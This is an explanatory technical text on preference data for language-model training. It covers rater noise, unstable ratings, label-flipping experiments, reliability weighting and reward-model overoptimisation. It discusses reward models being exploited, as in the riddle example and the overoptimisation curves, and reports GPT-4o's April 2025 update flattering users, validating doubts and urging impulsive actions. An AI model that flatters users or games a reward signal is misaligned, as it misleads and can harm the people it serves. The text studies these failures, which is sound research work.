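OpenAI's summarisation data help distinguish independent errors from coin-toss pairs. Taking the majority of three raters' labels instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to 78% if raters and researchers all erred independently at the same rate, and not at all if all disagreement came from coin-toss pairs. Independent errors are therefore a fair approximation for these summaries, though not necessarily for questions of ethics or taste.

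### Errors that more labels don't remove

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A single label is then wrong 70% of the time, the majority of three raters is wrong 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong 92% of the time. If raters instead make independent errors 15% of the time, the majority is wrong 6% of the time with three raters and 0.3% with eleven. Adding raters makes the majority label more consistent in both cases, but makes it more accurate only when the errors are independent. Raters who share a bias agree with each other, so high agreement doesn't show that their labels are correct.

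Developers can turn some systematic errors into random ones. Broukhim and colleagues found that raters scored the answer they saw second a little higher. If developers show each answer second in half of cases, this bias cancels on average.

Other effects of presentation have no such fix. Broukhim and colleagues gave some people answers as text and others the same words as speech. With about nine ratings averaged per answer, the two groups favoured the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts. Many pairs had close scores, and the groups agreed more often when the scores were further apart. Still, hiring more readers would only give a more reliable measure of which answer people prefer to read, not which they prefer to hear.

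Raters' criteria can also drift as they gain experience. OpenAI checked for this in its summarisation work by including a standard kind of comparison in most batches. The rate at which raters preferred each side stayed roughly constant.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

All this arithmetic takes for granted that a rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute that in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They sort ratings into four categories:

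| Category | What produces the rating | What they recommend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater builds a view from whatever is salient at that moment | Ask more carefully, interpret cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | Fix the task or screen raters |
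| Genuine preference | A real attitude, possibly not fully formed | Train on it |

Misread criteria are a separate problem, because tests of consistency can't detect them. The term "non-attitude" goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Research on constructed preferences found that people may choose A over B but give B the higher rating. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found a similar conflict in AI training data. The preferences implied by ratings disagreed with direct rankings in about 60% of cases, for both human and AI raters.

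Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two datasets with numerical scores. In PRISM, which collects people's scores for chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

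Those shares describe 44 cases picked for being inconsistent, so they don't imply that 57% of ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also relied on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, so it's unsurprising that they classified every inconsistent greeting as a non-attitude. PRISM participants saw several models' answers to their opening message together, so a greeting's score may have depended on the other answers shown with it.

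It is unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. The paper counts 136 inconsistent cases among 683 pairs of similar items, or 20%, but gives an average difference of 23.7 points over all 683. Both figures can be right only if the inconsistent pairs differed by almost 60 points on average, but the 44 identical ones differed by 35.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent except in wording, and the ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. In four other pairs, one request was clearly worse, but raters scored the milder one more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time.

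The abstract states that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. According to the body of the paper, 13.19 points is the difference between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If both halves rated equally often, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that, or 6.6 points. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some close verdicts.

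Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale. A rater who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who makes distinctions can vary more. Filtering by consistency would then favour people who make few distinctions.

### The argument and the replies to it

The case that Ghafouri and colleagues make can be set out in four premises:

1. Preference training treats each rating as a measurement of a preference the rater already has.
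2. People often answer without such a preference, especially on unfamiliar questions about values.
3. A genuine preference should survive repetition and harmless changes of wording, and many ratings don't.
4. Unstable ratings lean in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove their effect.

They conclude that developers should test whether ratings are valid before working out how to combine them.

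Many comparisons, however, are easy. A rater can choose between a correct answer and a garbled one without a settled view of what makes an answer helpful, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such judgements are probably stable. Their evidence also comes from scores for single items, and someone whose score for an answer varies between 54 and 87 may still prefer it to a poor answer every time. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is more direct evidence that choices between two answers can be unstable too, but it comes from ten people.

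Choices that vary can still reveal a weak preference. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward 1.1 higher, which is a suitably modest gap. Even a pure non-attitude does limited harm if it is random, because a reward model trained on evenly split choices learns to score the two answers equally. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on weak preferences is often defensible. They are concerned about choices that depend on something irrelevant, such as wording or order, because a model might learn that dependence. The strength of their argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, which is supported by a correlation in one dataset that has a plausible alternative explanation.

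Another objection to filtering out inconsistent raters is that it changes whose views count. If those raters are more permissive, removing them makes the model stricter, and nobody has shown that the stricter verdicts are right. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgement, providing evidence, and exercising authority over how the system should behave. Dropping an unreliable rater is easy to justify in the first two roles but harder in the third, where it can mean denying people a say because they changed their minds.

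There is no evidence yet that filtering for consistency produces better models. Ghafouri and colleagues write that its effect on reward models "remains an open empirical question". They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits did little to explain which raters were inconsistent, so developers can't use those traits to screen raters in advance.

Wu offers different evidence that raters hold their preferences weakly. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices, but on 200 occasions the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. But the page showed only one answer, so some people may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they had chosen, and their original choice could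 still have been a good one.

### Training on flipped labels

Researchers measure the damage from noisy labels by flipping some labels on purpose and training on the result. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth, so the researchers knew exactly which labels were wrong. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summaries and dialogue, at noise rates from 5% to 50%.

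Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This acceleration is expected because the number of labels needed is 6 times the noise-free number at 30% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels were random. Raising β didn't reduce the damage.

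Gao and colleagues also put the noise in real preference data at 20% to 40%, a range that later papers repeat. This range reflects how often labels disagree with a reference, such as an expert's choice. If the reference is sometimes wrong too, the labels' error rate is lower than the rate of disagreement.

Wang, Liu and colleagues flipped labels in human datasets and compared ordinary DPO with a version whose loss corrects for noise. These are the win rates of Llama 3.2 3B against its starting model, with GPT-5 as the judge:

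| Labels flipped | DPO, dialogue | Corrected loss, dialogue | DPO, summaries | Corrected loss, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 72.2% | 86.3% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 90.4% | 64.6% | 85.3% |
| 40% | 69.8% | 85.6% | 56.1% | 77.2% |

The dialogue data came from HH-RLHF. If a quarter of those labels were already wrong, as 63% agreement implies, flipping a random 40% of all the labels leaves about 45% wrong. The model trained with DPO still beat the starting model 70% of the time, which fits what Gao and colleagues found at that noise rate.

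Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking, and these often include mislabelled pairs. The corrected loss gives almost no weight to pairs whose labels strongly contradict that ranking. But it assumes that all raters would prefer the same answer if nobody made mistakes. With an assumed error rate of 20%, it treats an 80–20 split as unanimous, even if the 20% really preferred the answer they chose.

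Gains from robust training methods don't always reflect resistance to added noise. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy at predicting human choices from 63.6% to 55.2%. The accuracy of Dr. DPO, a robust variant, fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. That drop was nearly as large as DPO's, and most of Dr. DPO's lead existed before any labels were flipped.

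Noisy labels can also weaken a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. When Wu flipped 10% of HH-RLHF's labels, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Accuracy depends on which answer scores higher, and noise that weakens a preference from 90% to 78% doesn't change which answer is preferred. The size of the score gap, which determines how much training changes the language model, was more sensitive to noise. It halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for an 86-million-parameter reward model and 33% for a 2-billion-parameter one.

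The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, most of the signal remained if the flips were on the clearest pairs, but almost none remained if they were on the closest pairs. Real raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so experiments that flip labels at random may understate the harm.

Some wrong labels come from software bugs rather than raters. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. People found the bug only by reading the data months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

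### Weighting raters by reliability

If some raters are more accurate than others, the more accurate raters' votes should count for more. One way to identify them is to show raters a few pairs twice and see whether their labels match. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares this with checking raters against experts, and points out that comparing a rater's own two labels keeps out differences of opinion between people. However, a rater who misreads a pair the same way both times still passes the check. Where raters give numerical scores, *PEBS* (2026) instead adjusts for differences in how they use the scale.

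Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability without repeats or experts. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), needs several raters per pair and works as follows:

1. From the votes, estimate the probability that each pair's true label is A, B or a tie.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each label when the true label is A, B or a tie.
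3. Use those rates to re-estimate the true labels, and repeat until the figures settle.
4. Drop the pairs that come out as ties. Train on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4. A therefore has an 80% chance of being the better answer, although a majority vote would choose B.

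The weighting in the last step is mild. In one scaling that Huang and colleagues tested, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and one that equally reliable raters split 3–2 on gets 0.51.

Huang and colleagues added RGPO to DPO, SimPO and IPO (another relative of DPO), using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and two human-labelled datasets. Across three measures of win rate, adding RGPO improved the result in 32 of 36 comparisons and worsened it in 4, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. For Llama 3 8B with DPO on the MultiPref dataset, the win rate on the Arena-Hard test rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while for Qwen2.5 7B it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

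RGPO's gains averaged about 1 point with DPO and IPO and 8 points with SimPO. Much of the SimPO gain came from runs where SimPO alone had made the model much worse. On the second dataset, HelpSteer2, SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO raised it only to 26.1%.

Most of the improvement with DPO came from re-estimating the labels rather than from the weighting. Re-estimation raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on fewer pairs. Removing the pairs raters felt least confident about gave part of the benefit, with an Arena-Hard win rate of 45.2%.

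HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list in place of a rater ID. Each resulting reliability score may therefore reflect several people's ratings. MultiPref identifies its 227 raters, and the lowest scores in that dataset mostly went to people who had labelled very few pairs.

RGPO assumes that every comparison has one true label, and it scores raters by how well their votes fit the labels it infers. A rater with a stable minority taste therefore gets a low score for the same reason as one who clicks at random, and both raters' votes count for less. Showing both raters the same pairs again would distinguish them.

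## Sparse feedback and the reward model that fills the gaps

People rate only a small sample of the answers a model could write, so even error-free ratings would leave most of its behaviour unrated. Feedback can be sparse because there are few labels, because each label carries little information, or because the rated prompts and answers leave out much of what users ask. Buying more labels solves only the first problem. Developers have to ask raters different questions if each label carries too little information, and use different prompts and answers if coverage is poor.

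### How sparse the ratings are

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF. Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025. If each user asked only one question a week, there would be roughly 2,100 questions in a single week for every comparison in Community Alignment. Companies may have much larger private datasets, but Lambert describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF.

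A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so all the choices in HH-RLHF contain at most 21 kilobytes, the size of about 21,000 characters of plain text. Rater errors reduce the information to 0.2 bits per choice, or about 4 kilobytes in total. The prompts and answers contain far more information than the raters' choices.

Raters provide more information when asked for more detailed feedback. A full ranking of four answers carries up to 4.6 bits, and a ranking of nine carries up to 18.5. Lambert also mentions written comments and feedback on individual words, which carry more information but are more complicated to collect.

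Even a large set of detailed labels can miss some subjects. A million detailed rankings of poems, for example, would give a reward model little direct evidence about medical advice.

### The return on more labels

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much extra labels help by replacing the human raters with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project and treating its scores as the truth. This gave them cheap labels and let them look up the "true" quality of any answer, which nobody can do with human raters.

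Smaller reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons labeled by the large model hardly improved on guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Averaged over model sizes, the loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve the answers that the reward models selected.

Beyond that threshold, returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They used each trained model for best-of-n sampling and recorded the highest true reward it reached at any n up to 8,192. The results closely followed

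peak true reward = a + b × √ln(number of comparisons)

By this formula, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons gives 41% of the total gain between 600 and 300,000, and the last 270,000 comparisons give 33%. Aouad and colleagues found the same trend when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a curve in ln(number of comparisons) without the square root fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the general pattern that additional comparisons help less and less.

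The experiment also varies the number of labels and the number of prompts together. Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons per prompt and added prompts, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may come from wider coverage as much as from more labels. They found each peak by looking at the true reward, which a developer working with human raters can't do so easily.

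Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simplified model in which training amounts to picking a good answer from a list after seeing some comparisons. The true rewards of the answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, and a KL divergence of at most K nats from the starting model, the average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.001 and M = 100,000, the logarithm is 5.3, so the limit on the gain stops rising once the model has moved 5.3 nats. With ten times as many comparisons, it stops rising at 7.6 nats, and its maximum increases from 3.3σ to 3.9σ. A developer with more labels can let the model move only slightly further.

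The proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers it doesn't include. Developers train reward models to generalise to such answers, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to real reward models. The experiments are better evidence of diminishing returns in practice than the proof is.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A developer who can't afford more labels can choose more informative pairs to label. Suppose 99 of 100 available pairs differ only in length and one differs only in politeness. If raters label 10 pairs drawn at random, there is a 90% chance that none of them sees the politeness pair.

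Optimal design, a branch of statistics, spreads the labels so as to minimise the largest remaining uncertainty. In this example, that means maximising

share of labels on length × share of labels on politeness

The product is highest when each gets half, so five raters should judge the single politeness pair. The calculation uses only the answers, so a developer can do it before collecting any ratings.

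*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to lists of answers and tested it on 2,000 questions from HH-RLHF. With 300 queries, the method ranked answers as accurately as the best alternatives, including random choice, did with 1,000. On Nectar, a dataset with several chatbots' answers to each question, its accuracy with 150 queries matched the closest competitor's with 500.

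The savings could be smaller for a real reward model. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the raters and assumed that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of 36 or 100 known features. A language model has no such fixed list, and the researchers leave testing that case to future work.

### Answers too alike to compare

Even the best choice of pairs can't reveal a preference for a trait if the available answers don't differ on it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but the model may offer only secular answers.

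Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples chosen to represent each country's population. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests. Some answers were written to reflect traditional or secular values, and others to emphasise security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

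Sampling more answers from the same model didn't widen the range of values much. Only 15% of sets of four answers had at least one that reflected traditional values, and 30% had at least one that emphasised security. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model for four answers with diverse values, as they did for Community Alignment, the figures rose to 60% and 53%, even though the request named no particular values.

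The researchers also tested whether varied candidate answers matter for training. They used the prompts from PRISM to prepare three sets of answers: independent samples from one Llama model, the original answers from 21 models, and varied answers from the one Llama model. GPT-4o labelled each set in favour of a chosen value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on those labels. Models trained on either of the first two sets beat the original model about as often as chance would predict, while those trained on the varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time.

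GPT-4o labeled all three sets, so the difference comes from the answers. It also judged the final models, so the test fairly measures whether models can learn GPT-4o's labels, but not whether people would like the results. The test does show that a model can train on thousands of consistent labels and still learn almost nothing about a preference.

Varied answers may make preference data less effective. Lambert reports that the data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because the reward model then learns from the kind of text it will score. But such a model's default answers tend to be alike. Asking it for deliberately different answers is a compromise, since it would rarely write some of them by default.

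### From rated answers to unrated ones

A reward model scores unrated answers by applying patterns from the rated ones. If raters usually preferred longer answers, it may score a very long answer highly, even though no rater compared an answer of that length and most would dislike it.

Ordinary errors in a reward model's scores make training less effective but not harmful. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because error accounts for the other point. Picking higher-scoring answers still improves quality, but by half as much as it raises the score. True quality can fall only if the errors behave differently for extreme answers, for example because the reward model never learned where "longer is better" stops being true.

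Gao and colleagues show this with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Their language model wrote many answers, and a small reward model picked the one it scored highest:

| Number of answers | Answer picked | Small reward model's score | "True" score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

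With more answers to choose from, the reward model picked a description of a tornado over the right answer. The large model that supplied the "true" scores also rated the pothole above the sponge, so those scores contain errors too.

### The overoptimisation curves

Single questions like this one vary a lot, but averages over many questions follow a regular curve. Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as a model moves away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found

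true reward after best-of-n = d × (a − b × d)

true reward after reinforcement learning = d × (a − b × ln d)

The starting model's reward is set to 0, and the constants a and b depend on the reward model and the training method. The constant a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b describes how much the reward model's errors reduce the gains later.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. At a KL divergence of 4 nats, d is 2 and the true reward is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. This is the peak, which a developer reaches by picking from about 150 answers. At 9 nats, which takes about 22,000 answers, the true reward falls to 0.75. At 16 nats it is back to 0, the same as the starting model's. The small reward model's score rises throughout, so a developer can't use it to tell when to stop.

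Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the curve for up to 60,000. That is good evidence for the formula in their set-up. True reward peaked higher with larger reward models, and training them on more comparisons also raised true reward and reduced overoptimisation. A larger language model started out better and gained less, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model.

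In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty in the RLHF objective worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, a model trained with the penalty had no higher true reward than one trained without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Fresh ratings could help more, because they cover the new kinds of answer that training produces. If a developer splits the same total distance into k rounds of reinforcement learning and trains a new reward model before each round, the formula predicts an extra true reward of b × d × ln(k). This assumes a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Meta collected ratings for Llama 2 in 14 stages, by Lambert's count.

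### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but models trained with it also get worse if training goes too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

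For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as models moved further from the starting model. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost at once. The largest, with 6.9 billion, was more robust and hardly declined with IPO. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

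The cause is again poor coverage. The DPO loss depends on only two answers per prompt and does not constrain the probabilities of the others. Suppose the starting model gives the chosen answer 40%, the rejected one 40% and all other answers 20%, and training changes these to 20%, 0.1% and 79.9%. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.46, even though the chosen answer is half as likely as before and the model now mostly writes answers that nobody rated.

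Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first improved as the probability of the chosen answers fell, then declined once it had fallen too far. They also found that the accuracy of a DPO model's implied reward on held-out pairs had almost no relation to the quality of its summaries. A developer therefore has to judge the model's own answers to notice the decline in win rates.

Developers who do use reward models can train several and combine their scores. If they take the lowest score, for example, an answer needs a high score from every model, so a single model's mistakes matter less. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies that found such ensembles helpful. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), says ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. This is probably because reward models trained on the same pairs share the same gaps. If they all learned that longer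 answers win, they will all give high scores to an answer that is far too long.

### Small biases in the ratings

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each trait, GPT-4o produced 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that trait, and three people judged each pair. The reward models gave the higher score to the answer the human majority had not chosen in 39.4% of comparisons. The figure was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, and about 15% for lists.

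These pairs isolate one trait at a time, so the 39.4% isn't comparable with the 26% of ordinary HH-RLHF pairs that SEAL's later reward model ranked in the opposite order from the raters. The 39.4% also overstates the models' errors. When people have no preference between two answers, the majority vote of three people is nearly random, and any reward model will contradict it about half the time. This probably explains much of the disagreement over flattery, where people and reward models chose the flattering answer about equally often overall.

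Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the biases to the ratings. They examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the collection that all four of their reward models were trained on. Raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. In the controlled pairs, the five traits had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

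The researchers conclude that reward models magnify small biases in the data. Part of that effect comes from their method, which counts how often the reward model scores one answer above the other, by any margin. A reward model that had learned the 54.4% preference for jargon exactly would score an answer with jargon only 0.18 higher than an otherwise equal answer without it, but it would do so every time, so the count would put its preference for jargon at 100%.

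But training can have the same effect. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, however small its lead. Under the RLHF objective with β = 0.1, a lead of 0.18 multiplies the odds of the answer with jargon by about 6, and the lead of 0.64 for lists multiplies the odds of a list by about 600. People also liked jargon less in the controlled pairs than in the training data. Answers with jargon may have won in the training data because they had better content, and the reward models may then have learned to score the jargon itself higher.

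Targeted labels can fill part of this gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite rejected answers to add one of the five traits, then trained the reward models to score the rewritten answers below the chosen ones. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But the training increased conflict for lists (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and flattery (from 40.6% to 44.4%), traits that the reward models had not favoured more than people did.

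### Accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it puts in the right order. A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better language model, because accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores. Reward variance is the spread of scores among the answers that the language model itself writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when this variance is low, however accurate the reward model is.

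Suppose a model writes answers A, B and C equally often and almost never writes D. Two reward models score them on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Answer | True reward | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The accurate reward model orders all six pairs correctly, but it uses nearly all of its scale to separate D from the rest. The less accurate one wrongly puts B above C and orders the other five pairs correctly. The language model starts with an average true reward of 0.6. Fully optimizing the RLHF objective at β = 0.1 raises this average to 0.63 with the accurate reward model and 0.85 with the less accurate one, because only the second strongly rewards the language model for avoiding A.

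Accuracy matters more the further training goes. With β close to 0, training on the accurate reward model produces C every time, for a true reward of 1, while training on the other produces B, for a true reward of 0.8. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, treating the scores of a strong reward model called ArmoRM as the truth. They trained several reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and other models' answers from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores.

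| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on Pythia's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Accurate, with low variance | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first few passes through the data, training with some reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM's scores. With longer training, though, true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall.

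After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. There were only a handful of reward models, and one had been built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. Averaging variance and accuracy gave the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

The table also shows that a reward model's measured accuracy depends on which answers it is tested on. The reward model trained only on other models' answers was among the most accurate on such answers and the least accurate on Pythia's, which it had to score during training. Public rankings test every reward model on the same answers, but when Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models.

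### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew for excessive flattery, is a useful test of how much sparse feedback can influence a model. The feedback involved was about as simple as feedback can be, since a thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives at most one bit and no reason. A common intuition is that a few such bits from a small share of users can have little influence because they can't outweigh everything else in training.

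OpenAI reported that, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI believes that several changes, including the use of users' clicks as feedback, together weakened its main reward signal, though each had looked beneficial alone. The company writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so probably amplified the shift toward them.

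An invented example shows how an extra signal can reverse a behaviour. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on clicks. With a weight of 0.2 on clicks, the flattering answer scores 0.1 lower overall, and training at β = 0.1 cuts its odds to about a third. With a weight of 0.6, it scores 0.1 higher, and the same training multiplies its odds by 2.7. The users' clicks are the same in both cases, but their effect depends on the weight, which applies to every answer the model writes during training, including answers to people who never click.

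The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison with a model trained without the clicks. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from user feedback. The labels may also have been plentiful. If one user in a thousand clicked once a week, OpenAI would collect 500,000 labels a week, about three times as many as in all of HH-RLHF. The case is therefore relevant to feedback with little information per label and uneven coverage, not to a shortage of labels.

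The headings experiment by Geng and colleagues is cleaner evidence because it had controls. In it, a preference for three headings over two led a model to write 81 headings. Here too, a slight, uninformative preference produced a large change that nobody wanted. Together, the two cases refute the general claim that sparse feedback has little influence.

The flattery also differs from the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiments, the source of the labels gave low scores to the final answers, whereas the users who tried the new GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests generally looked good too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the model. Both the clicks and the trial measured whether people liked an answer at the time. In its first statement, OpenAI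 said that it had focused too much on such short-term feedback. Gao and colleagues had noted that their experiments leave out failures in which the labels themselves differ from what people really want.

Who gives the rating may also matter. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose flattering answers only about half the time, but they were reading replies to opinions that GPT-4o or the researchers had made up, whereas ChatGPT's users were reading praise for their own ideas. Lambert discusses whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, a question inspired by John Schulman. A different rater could reward flattery less, but long conversations would then be hard to rate, because the writer can't continue until the rater has chosen an answer.

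## Whose ratings count when raters disagree

Raters can disagree even if none of them makes a mistake. One may prefer short answers and another thorough ones, and each would make the same choice again next month. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but not this kind of disagreement. Aggregation combines the raters' choices into a single score for each answer, which can't match every rater's preferences. The training method and the choice of answers to compare help determine whose preferences the score reflects.

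### A third answer that changes the winner

Suppose 60% of raters rank answer A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Each rater always follows their ranking, and the developer collects equally many comparisons of every pair. The answers then win this often:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
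| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A reward model fitted to these choices ranks B first, although most raters put A first. Its scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. The prediction is too high because B's score must also fit its unanimous wins over C. Training to the optimum with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of B against A by about 20.

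If the developer leaves C out, raters compare only A and B. A wins 60% of the time, and the same training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 58. The raters' preferences haven't changed, so the developer's choice of which answers to compare has decided which group prevails.

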